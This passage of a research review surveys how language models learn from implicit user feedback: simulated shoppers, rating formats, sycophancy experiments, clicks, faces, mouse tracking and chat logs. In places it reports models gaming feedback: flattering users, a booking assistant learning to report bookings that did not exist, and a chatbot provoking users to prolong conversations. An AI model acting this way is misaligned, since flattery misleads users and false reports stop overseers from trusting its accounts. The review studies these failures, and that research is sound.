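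In the 2025 version of the paper, the researchers accept that only experiments in real use could show how common the behaviour is. As partial support, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on annotators' feedback had similar effects in lower-stakes tasks. They expect users to be easier to game than annotators, because an assistant usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it. Evidence from an actual product came only in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update for being too flattering.

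### Small models that train every night

In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, feedback consistently rewarded the wrong behaviour. Kongsilp studied whether a system can keep learning from reactions without supervision when most of them are reasonable. Each day, a small model worked on 30 tasks, a judge decided which attempts were good enough, and the model trained on those overnight. Kongsilp calls a series of these days a life, and ran 127 lives lasting from two weeks to a year.

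In most of the experiments, the model had to buy products that matched a request in a simulated online shop. In the first experiment, users reacted plainly. They stayed silent 20% of the time and said "perfect" only after a fully correct purchase. The table gives scores out of 100 on shopping tasks that the model never trained on. Each score is an average over five lives, although one of the self-judging lives crashed. The score for the separate reader comes from a second experiment with the same users, in which learning from the true outcome scored 62.

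| Who chose the lessons | Score on day 14 | Standard deviation between lives |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 | 0.2 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 42 | 23 |
| A separate model that read the user's reaction | 40 | 21 |
| The model itself | 27 | 12 |
| The model itself, having also heard the user | 23 | 17 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14 | 2 |

The user's stated verdict never counted a failure as a success, but it supplied at most seven lessons in two weeks. Three of the runs that relied on it reached scores of 54 to 61, and two stayed near the starting level. Self-judgement supplied more lessons and raised the average score to 55 after a week, but scores then fell, even when the model also heard the user. Five runs of that kind continued for a year and ended with an average score of 5, while one that learned from the true outcome ended at 61.

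These scores mostly measure a very simple skill, which is buying something before the steps run out. Before training, the model bought something in only 19% of the test tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of learning from the true outcome, it bought something in 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. In lives that collapsed, the model had essentially stopped pressing the buy button.

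The study has other limits. Its models had only 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and larger ones might judge themselves better. Kongsilp is the sole author and designed both the shop's users and the reader that interpreted them. The comparison between judges is also slightly uneven, because the model got a second try at failed tasks under the other judges but not when the true outcome was the judge. The data and code are public.

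### Polite reactions to failure

The separate reader was a second small model that received the user's request and reaction but not the assistant's attempt. It stayed fixed during a life, so the learning model could not change how it read reactions. It did fairly well with the plain users. Kongsilp then made the users more lifelike. They could now thank the assistant warmly, complain politely, settle for a poor result or move on without comment. After an attempt that bought nothing, they gave up half the time.

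An improved version of the reader judged these users' reactions in five lives. Two scored 55 and 57 on day 14, close to the 62 reached with the true outcome. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. Each of these three had learned from at least one and at most three failures after which the user politely thanked the assistant and left. In one case, a shopper wanted loafers, the model bought nothing, and the shopper replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" The reader gave this the highest possible score, with a confidence of 0.92.

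On average, the reader was much better than this suggests. In a later test on recorded reactions, it classified 70% of plain acceptances as approval, compared with 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints. Its J was therefore probably well above zero, and in theory learning should then move in the right direction on average. But with only a few lessons, learning can still move in the wrong direction. If four out of five attempts end without a purchase and half of those users give up, 30 attempts produce about 12 give-ups, and the reader would turn about two of them into lessons. Lives that used a reader had at most six lessons on their first night, so two bad ones could easily dominate.

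Once a model stops buying, it produces no successes for the reader to accept, so every later lesson is another misread failure and the damage continues. In the three collapsed lives, 96% to 100% of all lessons were failures. Learning also stops in Rad and colleagues' equation once every answer is bad, however accurate the feedback is.

Kongsilp's third reader first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict, and ignored it if not. It mistook only 1.0% of the recorded give-ups and polite complaints for approval, though its instructions included an example almost identical to one of the reactions the previous reader had misread. Four of its five lives scored 53 to 60 on day 14. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night. By day 60, the other four had also declined, to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They had received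 about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 from the true-outcome judge. Kongsilp doesn't know whether this scarcity caused the decline, and suggests testing this by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day.

Across 97 two-week lives in the shop, the share of failures among a life's lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its final score. Excluding lives that learned from the true outcome, the correlation was −0.61. Kongsilp acknowledges that the correlation is partly circular, because a collapsed model can only supply failures. The first night is better evidence, since all lives began at about the same level. Of the 20 lives that used a reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven had final scores of 3 or below, compared with none of the other 13.

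### When users cannot see the outcome

In Kongsilp's last experiment, the models worked in customer service for an airline and a retailer. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, played the customers. Unlike the shop's users, who always knew what the model had bought, these customers could not see the database in which the models changed bookings and orders. The third reader interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the lessons in this experiment were failures that customers had thanked the assistant for. One customer asked to cancel all their flights and thanked the assistant warmly, although it had not completed the task.

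The three larger models that learned from these reactions fell from solving 23% of the test tasks to 4% within 30 days. Learning from the true outcome also lowered their overall score, to 13%, perhaps because about three-quarters of the successful lessons came from the airline. With only three lives on each side, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. The contrast was clearer on airline tasks, where all three models that learned from the true outcome ended at 35%, and those that learned from reactions averaged 2%. The smaller models fell from 21% to 15% when they learned from reactions and to 13% when they learned from the true outcome. In both cases the whole loss was on telecom support tasks, which they had never practised.

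Conversations recorded before training help explain the airline result. The reader detected approval after 6% of successful airline tasks and 30% of failed ones, which gives a J of −0.24. For the retailer, the figures were 50% and 6%, which gives a J of 0.44. Some airline tasks could be solved only by refusing the customer's request, and customers were probably less grateful for a correct refusal than for a false assurance.

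Feedback contains no information about the outcome that the user lacked, so interpreting reactions better cannot remove this limit. If success and failure look the same to a user, the user approves of both equally often. The false-positive rate then equals one minus the false-negative rate, and J is zero, however honest the user is and however well their reactions are interpreted. J becomes negative if failures look better than successes. A system that writes its own account of what it did can cause this, as the booking assistant did when it learned to report bookings that did not exist.

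The limit applies to what users know when they react, and they may learn more afterward. Kongsilp suggests learning from later actions, such as returning a product or cancelling an order. These signals arrive late, but a customer whose flights were never cancelled will eventually notice the charge.

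## Studies of people giving scores and being observed

Simulated users have only the faults that researchers build into them, so researchers have to study real people to learn how inconsistent people are or how much flattery sways them. In a study, researchers can control what each person sees and ask several people to judge the same answer, which is rarely possible in a product.

### Ratings and comparisons

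Developers often ask people to choose between two answers because this seems easier than scoring a single answer. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) points out that researchers had promoted such comparisons for training language models without evaluating their reliability. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) compared the two formats in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, after an attempt to learn from star ratings in a live shop failed.

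The study used 800 English translations of sentences from German talks. Sixteen students rated single translations from 1 to 5, and 14 students chose between two translations or stated no preference. Some items appeared twice to check whether raters gave consistent answers. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

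| | Five-point ratings | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters (α) | 0.23, or 0.28 after standardising | 0.24 |
| Raters' agreement with themselves (α) | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Strength of correlation between learned reward and translation quality | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Translation score after training (27.0 before) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

Scores and comparisons were about equally reliable. People agreed with themselves somewhat more when comparing answers, but there were so few raters that the difference could be due to chance. If strict raters judge some answers and lenient raters judge others, the difference in strictness looks like a difference in quality. Standardising corrects for this by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by the spread of their ratings, which puts strict and lenient raters on the same scale. It works only for people who have rated several answers, which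 many users of a product never do.

The translation score measures overlap with a human translation. Kreutzer and colleagues also trained the system on automatic scores for the same 800 translations, computed from human translations, and it reached 28.2. The students' inconsistency therefore lowered the translation score very little. With an automatic score for every new attempt, the system reached 32.5, so the small amount of feedback limited it much more than errors in the feedback did. Keeping only the eight most self-consistent raters raised agreement between them to 0.51 but left the translation score at 28.1.

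This is encouraging, but two training choices helped the reward models. Kreutzer and colleagues averaged several people's ratings of each translation, and they drew about 80% of the training examples from 90,000 other translations with automatic scores. Their main results don't show how well a reward model trained on the human ratings alone would have done.

Ratings and comparisons can also favour different answers. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people rate a small language model's answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, choose between pairs of the same answers. They converted the ratings into choices, counting equal ratings as a tie, and found that these matched the direct choices in only 40.6% of 500 comparisons. Unrelated judgements with the same proportions of ties and wins would have matched in 33%.

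Most of the disagreements involved a tie in one format and a winner in the other. The two formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of all comparisons. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same answer about two-thirds of the time. Some of this is disagreement between people, since a fourth person's choices matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called a tie. But the format also seems to change what people pay attention to. In one case, people who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated them separately marked the dense answer down for not following the instructions.

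The measured benefit of a feedback format also depends on how people evaluate the results. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results by comparison, the model trained on comparisons raised the win rate against a reference system by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5.0 for the rating-trained model. A developer who both collects comparisons and tests the product with them will therefore probably overestimate the advantage of comparisons.

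### Flattering advice

Averaging over enough people would remove much of this inconsistency, but not the error that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. Sycophancy here means affirming what users have done, whether or not they were right. The researchers first tested 11 language models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Even when the forum had decided against the writer, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

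The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four such posts, without knowing the forum's verdict, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set either to affirm their actions or not to.

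The table gives the estimated effect of an affirming reply compared with a critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
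| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

In relative terms, participants rated the quality of affirming replies 9% to 15% higher. In the tone and live-chat experiments, their trust was 6% to 9% higher and they were 13% more likely to say they would return.

This is direct evidence of bias in deliberate judgements. If the forum's verdicts were right, the critical replies to the imagined conflicts gave better advice and should have been rated higher. Participants instead rated the affirming replies 0.64 to 0.90 points higher in quality, so on that assumption the bias is larger than that gap. The evidence from the live chats is less clear because nobody had judged who was in the wrong. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain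 that they had asked for ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts, so some of the participants whom the chatbot affirmed may well have behaved reasonably.

The bias is modest for any one rating, but training adds up many such ratings. The confidence interval for the live chats implies that quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a random rating of an affirming chatbot would be higher than a random rating of a critical one about 59% of the time.

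In simulations by Williams and colleagues, an assistant learned to identify a small minority of users whose feedback it could game. Cheng and colleagues found no personal trait that significantly changed how much affirmation raised people's ratings and trust. An assistant would therefore not need to identify gullible users to gain from taking people's side, although this doesn't mean that everyone is equally susceptible.

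Knowing about flattery may not protect people from it. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says users know that models flatter them (Stanford University, 2026). Yet participants often called the affirming models "objective" or "fair". They rated replies lower when they believed an AI had written them, but affirmation changed their view of the conflict just as much.

Users may rate obvious flattery lower than quiet agreement. University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes an experiment in which a chatbot that shifted its opinions towards the user's seemed less genuine when it also complimented them, while participants often found it more authentic when its tone was neutral. Similarly, in the *Science* study, affirmation increased trust in the adviser's integrity, but a warm, human-like style reduced that gain. Training on ratings might therefore produce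 a chatbot that stops complimenting users but still agrees with them.

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation only with disapproval, so they can't show whether people like flattery or just dislike criticism. The researchers considered a neutral reply, but people tended to read it as approval. A group at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy is testing how people respond to different levels of sycophancy. The *Science* study also relied on participants' stated intentions to return, and its sample covers a single country.

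### Search clicks and position

Behavioural signals have biases of their own. The best-known example is clicks on web search results, which a search company can record by the million without asking anyone for an opinion. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, first published in 2005, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2017) tracked people's eyes as they searched and compared their clicks with separate judgements of how relevant each result was. They concluded that clicks are informative but biased.

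A search log records which results someone clicked but not which ones they looked at. People mostly read from the top and often stop before the end of the page, so a good result near the bottom may get no clicks because nobody saw it. To test whether position also affected the choice between results that people had seen, the researchers swapped the top two results on some pages and reversed the whole list on others. People still tended to click the top result even when the one below it was more relevant. When the list was reversed, putting poor results first, they clicked on less relevant results than usual.

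Click rates are a poor measure of quality because they also depend on how many people look at each result. Suppose 90% of people look at the first result and 30% of those find it worth clicking, while 40% look at the third and 60% of those find it worth clicking. The first result gets clicks from 27% of people and the third from 24%, although the third is twice as attractive to those who see it. Dividing each click rate by the share of people who looked would correct for this, but not for people's extra trust in whatever comes first.

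Joachims and colleagues found that clicks are more reliable as relative preferences than as absolute judgments of relevance. If someone skips the first two results and clicks the third, they probably preferred the third to both of the others. Position bias favors higher results, so it can't explain the choice. The click doesn't show that the third result was good, since it may only have been better than the first two, and it gives no information about a fourth result that the person never reached. In Jeon and colleagues' theory, a person chooses from a set of options C, and eye tracking shows which options belong in that set.

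The rule can only show that people prefer a lower result to a higher one. A click on the top result yields no comparison, so the evidence always favours changing the current order. A later study by Joachims, Radlinski and Granka (2007) found that such preferences are also accurate across a series of reworded searches. If someone skips the results of one search, rewords it and then clicks a result, that result can be compared with the ones they skipped earlier.

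Users of chat products seldom click the links in an answer, but order and layout can still affect how they read and judge answers. In the study by Chang and colleagues, people who saw two chatbot answers side by side read the left one faster. When people saw one answer at a time, they preferred the current answer to the previous one 70% of the time. The later answers may have been better, but a reward model trained on these judgements could learn to favour whichever answer came last.

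### Facial reactions

People mostly don't choose their facial expressions, so *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* presents a two-stage method that learns their meaning from examples. In the first stage, people watch a system whose rewards the researchers know, and a neural network learns to predict those rewards from people's faces. In the second, the network interprets people's reactions to a system without being given that system's rewards.

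For the first stage, 17 people watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. It earned $6 for picking up a passenger and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock or $5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on its earnings, which gave them a reason to care about the known reward. The taxi often headed for the wrong objects so that the viewers would react. Software measured the viewers' face and head movements, and the network learned to predict from a few seconds of these measurements which of the three rewards the taxi had just received. The network had no information about the game itself, so that it could also work with other tasks.

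The second stage infers the reward for each kind of object. There are six ways to assign the three rewards to the three kinds of object. Each time the taxi hits an object, the method multiplies the probability of each assignment by the probability that the network gives to the reward assigned to that object. Suppose the taxi hits an object of kind A, and from the viewer's face the network gives a probability of 0.5 to +6 and 0.2 to −5. The probability of assignments in which A is worth +6 then rises by a factor of 2.5 relative to those in which it is worth −5. After ten such reactions the factor would be about 9,500 if the network's errors were independent, but they are unlikely to be independent if the viewer habitually smiles at bad news.

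The researchers tested the method in three ways:

- On recordings of the same 17 people that they had kept out of training, the network ranked the three kinds of object significantly better than chance.
- Ten new people watched a taxi that adjusted its driving to their faces as it went. Nine of the ten taxis earned more than one driving at random. In seven sessions, the method ended up giving the highest probability to rewards that lead to the best driving.
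- Fourteen of the original participants watched a robot arm sort cans from other objects. The network's scores, averaged over all viewers, ranked eight of the robot's movements with a Kendall's τ of 0.70, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is the average for random guessing.

These results show that faces contain usable information about reward, but beating random guesses or random driving is a weak test. Only the live test used new people, and the researchers call it preliminary.

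Differences between people limit the method, because some viewers reveal less than others and some observers read faces better. Six of the researchers watched the recordings with the meaning of the objects hidden and themselves tried to rank the rewards. Their average τ was 0.21, with individual averages between −0.18 and 0.57, and only the best of the six did significantly better than chance. The network mostly did poorly on the same viewers that the researchers found difficult.

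Smiles were common but hardly related to whether something good or bad had happened, although several earlier systems had treated every smile as praise. Frowns and nods were more informative, and typically began about one and a half seconds after the event. It was hard to tell from a single gesture whether the taxi had lost one dollar or five. A designer could train a separate network for each user, but this would require watching each user react to events of known value.

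Most of the participants were computer science students, and their average age was 20. They sat in a quiet room and only had to watch, whereas a person who uses an assistant while working may be frowning at an email rather than at the assistant. The researchers also warn that a network may misread people from groups poorly represented in its training data.

The participants knew about the recording and consented to it, but the researchers told them only that it was "for research purposes", because asking them to teach the taxi would have turned their reactions into deliberate signals. The researchers debriefed everyone afterwards. A company that watched its users all the time would have no natural moment for a debriefing, and the paper warns that companies could secretly record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages to infer their beliefs. However, people who know a system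 responds to their faces can put on expressions to control it, so a network trained on people who don't know how a company will use their reactions may stop working once the company tells them.

### Mouse and gaze

Chang and colleagues applied a similar idea to chatbot answers. They collected 1,336 questions from 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers chose topics from Wikipedia, asked at least three questions about each and judged the answers, while the website recorded their mouse positions and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking.

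For 695 of the questions, workers compared two answers side by side. The researchers trained models to predict which answer the worker preferred, then used the predictions to train eight language models of roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters. GPT-4.1-mini scored their answers from 1 to 10 before and after this training.

| What the preference model used | Preferences predicted correctly | Average gain in answer score |
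|---|---|---|
| Text of the question and answers | 55% | 0.12 |
| All measures of behaviour and length | 61% | not reported |
| The 50 most useful measures | 64% | 0.19 |
| The same, without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| The same, without the mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| The workers' stated preferences, with no prediction | – | 0.11 |

The rise from 55% to 64% is probably an overestimate. The researchers tested each model by five-fold cross-validation, training it on four-fifths of the data and testing it on the rest, five times over. But they had already chosen the 50 measures using all the data, including the answers to be predicted. A measure that happened to match the preferences in the test data was therefore more likely to be chosen and to seem predictive. The model with all the measures, which avoids this bias, reached 61%. About five of the nine points of improvement are therefore unaffected by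 the bias, and the other three or four could come from the biased selection or from a real benefit of removing useless measures.

How the researchers divided the data could also matter, because 27 people completed 80% of the tasks. If questions from the same person appeared in both the training and the test data, the model could have learned that person's habits and would do worse with new people. The identity of the most active workers did not improve the predictions, so this problem is less likely but still possible.

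Predictions with 61% accuracy would still be useful in large quantities. When people prefer the left and right answers about equally often, this accuracy corresponds to a J of about 0.21, compared with 0.11 for the text alone. The number of judgements needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to the square of J, so using the behavioural measures would reduce it to roughly a quarter. However, this J measures agreement with people's stated preferences. If they preferred the answer that flattered them, a model that predicts their preferences from how they use the mouse will reproduce that bias.

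The results after training are harder to interpret. The largest gain, 0.35, came from the model without gaze, which was slightly less accurate than the most accurate one. The most accurate model produced a gain of 0.19, within the margin of error of the 0.12 from the text alone. Chang and colleagues suspect that noise in the gaze data harmed training. Strangely, predictions from the mouse data also worked better than the workers' own stated preferences, which the predictions were meant to match. The researchers point out that their training method gives more weight to confident predictions, whereas the stated preferences came without a measure of confidence. A preference model may also smooth out some of the workers' random errors.

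In a small check, pairs of workers compared answers to 30 questions from one of the language models before and after training. They preferred its answers after training on the 64% model to its earlier ones by 50% to 37%. They preferred its earlier answers to those it gave after training on the text-based predictions by 47% to 29%. The researchers did not repeat this check for the model without gaze, which had the largest gain.

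Mouse movements are much more useful on long answers, because the mouse follows the eyes closely only when an answer is long enough to scroll. On those answers it shows how far people read, and they tended to read further in answers they liked. On short answers, the preference model relied more on gaze. The gain from the mouse-based predictions was therefore about twice as large for long answers (0.43) as for short ones (0.22). The language models' answers became about 11% shorter on average, so the training did not simply teach them to write more.

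Another problem is that the workers read the answers knowing they would have to choose between them. Some of the measures also covered the time they spent choosing, when their mouse movements may have partly reflected the choice they were about to make. Ordinary users read for their own purposes and often leave once they have what they need, so reading further might mean that an answer was good or that it took too long to get to the point.

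The workers consented to the recording and had to calibrate their webcams before each session, which reminded them that the website was tracking them. The researchers kept no video and removed the workers' identities from the published data, but they warn that their results could encourage companies to track users' mouse or eye movements without consent. Companies have more reason to track the mouse, because mouse tracking needs no camera and gave better results than eye tracking. Users can choose not to press a thumbs-down button, but they can't choose to withhold their mouse movements if they don't know that the system uses them as feedback. They also can't object if the system wrongly treats a pause to answer the phone as interest in the text.

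## Evidence from conversation and usage logs

The people in these studies knew that researchers wanted their judgements, whereas logs of ordinary use come from people who want answers for themselves. A company can collect these logs at almost no extra cost, and they may contain millions of messages from the kinds of people who will use the next version of the product.

Logs usually don't record the true outcome. A log may contain the code an assistant wrote and the user's thanks, but not whether the code worked. Users may also thank an assistant politely after a failure, as Kongsilp's simulated shoppers did.

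The answers in a log are not assigned to requests at random. Suppose an assistant gives short answers to easy questions and long answers to hard ones, and users thank it for 10% of the easy answers and 4% of the hard ones, whatever their length. The log will show that short answers are thanked two and a half times as often, even though shortening the long ones would not earn more thanks. A/B tests solve this problem, but only a company with a live product can run them. A log also contains a reaction to only one answer per request, often one from an older system, so it can't show how the same user would have reacted to a different answer.

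### Star ratings and searches in an online shop

An early attempt to train on such logs involved eBay's system for translating English product titles into Spanish. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) compared shoppers' star ratings with their search behaviour.

Shoppers who moved the mouse over a translated product title saw the original and could rate the translation from one to five stars. The log contained about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, and half of the titles had five stars. Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the same translations, and their ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05). Shoppers gave one title, for bush beans, an average of one star, while the annotators gave it 4.7. But the annotators hardly agreed with each other, so shoppers' carelessness may not be the only reason the ratings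 did not correlate. The shoppers may also have been rating the picture, the product or the whole purchase.

The search log came from a shopping site that translated Spanish queries into English, found matching products and showed their titles in Spanish. The researchers kept 164,065 titles that shoppers had clicked and rewarded each word in a translated title that also appeared in the shopper's query. One shopper had searched for "candado bicicleta", a bicycle lock, but the title used "cerradura", which usually means a lock built into a door, instead of the shopper's word "candado".

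| What the system learned from | Translation score | Query words found in the title |
|---|---|---|
| No product titles | 28.4 | 46.0% |
| Star ratings as reward | 28.2 | not reported |
| Randomised star ratings as reward | 28.2 | not reported |
| Imitating all rated translations, ignoring the stars | 34.5 | 62.9% |
| Imitating all clicked translations | 34.4 | 63.2% |
| The same, with a reward for query words | 34.5 | 68.1% |

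Training the translation system on users' star ratings improved it no more than training it on random ratings. A reward model trained on the users' ratings did not help either. Optimising the system against it raised the predicted ratings but not the translation score, because the reward model overrated translations with serious faults.

Search behaviour was more useful, but most of the improvement came from imitating the old system's translations, regardless of shoppers' feedback. This raised the translation score by about six points because the new system had never seen product titles before. The reward for query words added only about 0.1 points. Its main benefit was to increase the share of query words that appeared in titles by five percentage points, which is close to what the reward measured. Without imitation, this reward would have taught the system to write titles made up only of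 query words.

### Longer conversations and happier replies

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, compared several feedback signals in a chatbot for casual conversation. They used 3.1 million messages sent by BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Meta, between August 2022 and January 2023. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict how the user would react to a message, such as whether they would reply or whether the reply would be joyful. The chatbot then wrote 20 possible messages and sent the one the classifier scored highest. This method, called best-of-n selection, favours the same kinds of message that reinforcement learning on these signals would.

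Crowdworkers compared the chosen messages with those of the original chatbot. A language model checked 200 messages from each version for controversial or unfriendly content, and its answers matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time.

| Predicted reaction | Wins minus losses against the original | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
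| The user replies | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least 5 words, with positive sentiment | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| The user writes at least 5 words, with joy | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The chatbot became more confrontational when it chose messages to keep users talking, whatever their reply. Controversial messages rose from 34 to 49 in 200, and Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot was provoking users into replying once more. When it chose messages that would bring users joy, controversial messages fell from 34 to 17 in 200. The fall is more certain than the rise, which could just barely be due to chance.

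The crowdworkers' preferences would not have revealed the unfriendliness. Their instructions described a good message as sensible, engaging and friendly, yet the version that aimed for long replies did best against the original, even though it was unfriendly slightly more often. Pang and colleagues point out that aiming for joy has a drawback too, because a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as social injustice.

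### Whether the content of a complaint helps

Measuring only the length or mood of a reply discards most of what the user wrote. A complaint often explains what was wrong, just as the shopper's query supplied a better word. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a method for adapting a model to individual users, states that learning from such messages assumes the response after a user's feedback will, on average, satisfy them more than the previous one. It notes that this may not hold if the model misunderstands the feedback, the user is moving on to the next step instead of asking for a revision, or the user's goals have changed.

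Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of complaints is useful beyond showing that the user was dissatisfied. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write new answers to requests that had led to complaints. In one version they gave it only the request, and in the other they also gave it the original answer and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate 20,000 of the new answers. GPT-4 graded the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions that people wrote for testing, and WildBench, which has real requests that are more complex and about five times as long.

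The table gives the results for requests from WildChat, a log of conversations that people shared in exchange for free access to GPT models. The two sets of questions use different scales.

| Training answers | Short questions: Vicuna | Short questions: Mistral | Long questions: Vicuna | Long questions: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
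| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Including the complaints improved results on short questions but worsened them on long ones. With requests from a second log, LMSYS, including the complaints again lowered both models' scores on long questions. On short questions, it helped Vicuna slightly and made no difference to Mistral.

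Liu and colleagues suggest that long requests already make clear what the user wants. Training on complaints may teach a model to guess at unstated wishes instead of following those requests closely. This is plausible because the model's input during training doesn't include the complaint. For instance, if a user complained that a pasta recipe wasn't vegan, the model would learn to give vegan recipes to people who asked only for pasta.

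Another possible cause is that GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers used to find the complaints, was inaccurate. In conversations they had labelled by hand, it found only 36% of the messages containing feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Some of the new answers may therefore have been generated in response to an ordinary next request.

The value of feedback also depended on the user's original request. Liu and colleagues scored requests from 0 to 1 on qualities such as specificity and complexity. In LMSYS, requests scored 0.31 on average when chosen at random, 0.23 when they led to complaints and 0.18 when they led to praise. LMSYS comes from a website where people test and compare models, and many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to get around a model's safety rules. In WildChat, the three groups scored about the same.

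A complaint in LMSYS is therefore partly evidence of a vague request, and praise is partly evidence that the user was testing the model's limits. Refusals explain little of this pattern, since they made up less than 3% of the answers in every group. Training Vicuna simply to favour praised answers and avoid criticised ones barely changed its score on short questions, but lowered its score on long ones from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS and to 24.3 with WildChat. Mistral improved on short questions with both logs, but substantially on long ones only with WildChat.

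### Whether model judges miss the benefit

Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in September 2026 that feedback is useful but model judges fail to detect the improvement it brings. Without training any models, they had a large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) revise faulty answers, with and without the user's complaint, and used a stronger model to judge whether each revision resolved the complaint.

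Of 1,000 complaints from real conversations, the large model resolved 89% with the complaint in view and 70% without it. The small model resolved 53% and 26%. But a judge that did not see the complaint preferred the revision written without it in 55% of cases for the large model and 52% for the small one. Among cases where only the revision written with the complaint in view resolved it, the judge chose that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

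The measure of success is whether a revision addressed the feedback, which favours revisions written with that feedback. If a user wrongly insists that 1900 was a leap year, changing the answer to agree addresses the complaint but makes the answer worse. The judge was instructed to check for new errors, but even the human annotators couldn't be sure that the revisions had introduced no errors.

The judge's verdicts on real complaints were also unreliable. On 63 examples, their agreement with a human annotator had a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa is often low when most cases have the same answer, so the two may have agreed more often than this value suggests. For example, if the judge and the annotator each labeled 80% of complaints as resolved, they would agree on 68% by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean that they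 agreed on 76%.

If the judge made errors equally often on both kinds of revision, the measured gap would be the true gap multiplied by J, so the large model's true benefit would exceed 19 points. But if the judge credited revisions for visibly obeying the user even when they didn't solve the problem, the measured gap would be too large. Having people judge enough revisions of both kinds would show which error dominates.

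The same verdicts determined which cases the judge should have got right, so some of its apparent mistakes on real data may have been correct choices. A second experiment avoids much of this problem. The researchers took 500 good answers and made four faulty versions of each, for instance by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. They also generated complaints that correctly described the faults. The judge and the annotators agreed well on whether a fault had been resolved (kappa 0.81).

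With these complaints, the large model fixed 96% of the faults, compared with 86% without them, and the small model fixed 81%, compared with 49%. Telling the small model only that its answer was wrong raised its rate to 60%. When only the revision written with feedback fixed the fault, the judge chose the faulty revision 39% of the time for the large model and 17% for the small one. Judges can therefore miss real corrections, especially of faults they would struggle to find themselves. Pang and colleagues had found a similar weakness in an older judge, GPT-3.5, which agreed with the researchers on 64.5% of 200 comparisons, while crowdworkers agreed with them on 86%.

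This explains part of the earlier result but probably not all of it. GPT-4 graded both sets of questions for Liu and colleagues, and its grades showed an improvement on the short ones. It may have missed a similar improvement on the long ones because they were harder to judge, but nobody has tested this.

The two teams also used different complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only the 47.9% that should apply to everyone, whereas Liu and colleagues also kept personal wishes like the vegan recipe. Finally, a model revising an answer can use a complaint about that same answer, whereas a trained model has to apply what it learned to different requests. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training, but their experiments don't show this.

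### Learning by hindsight

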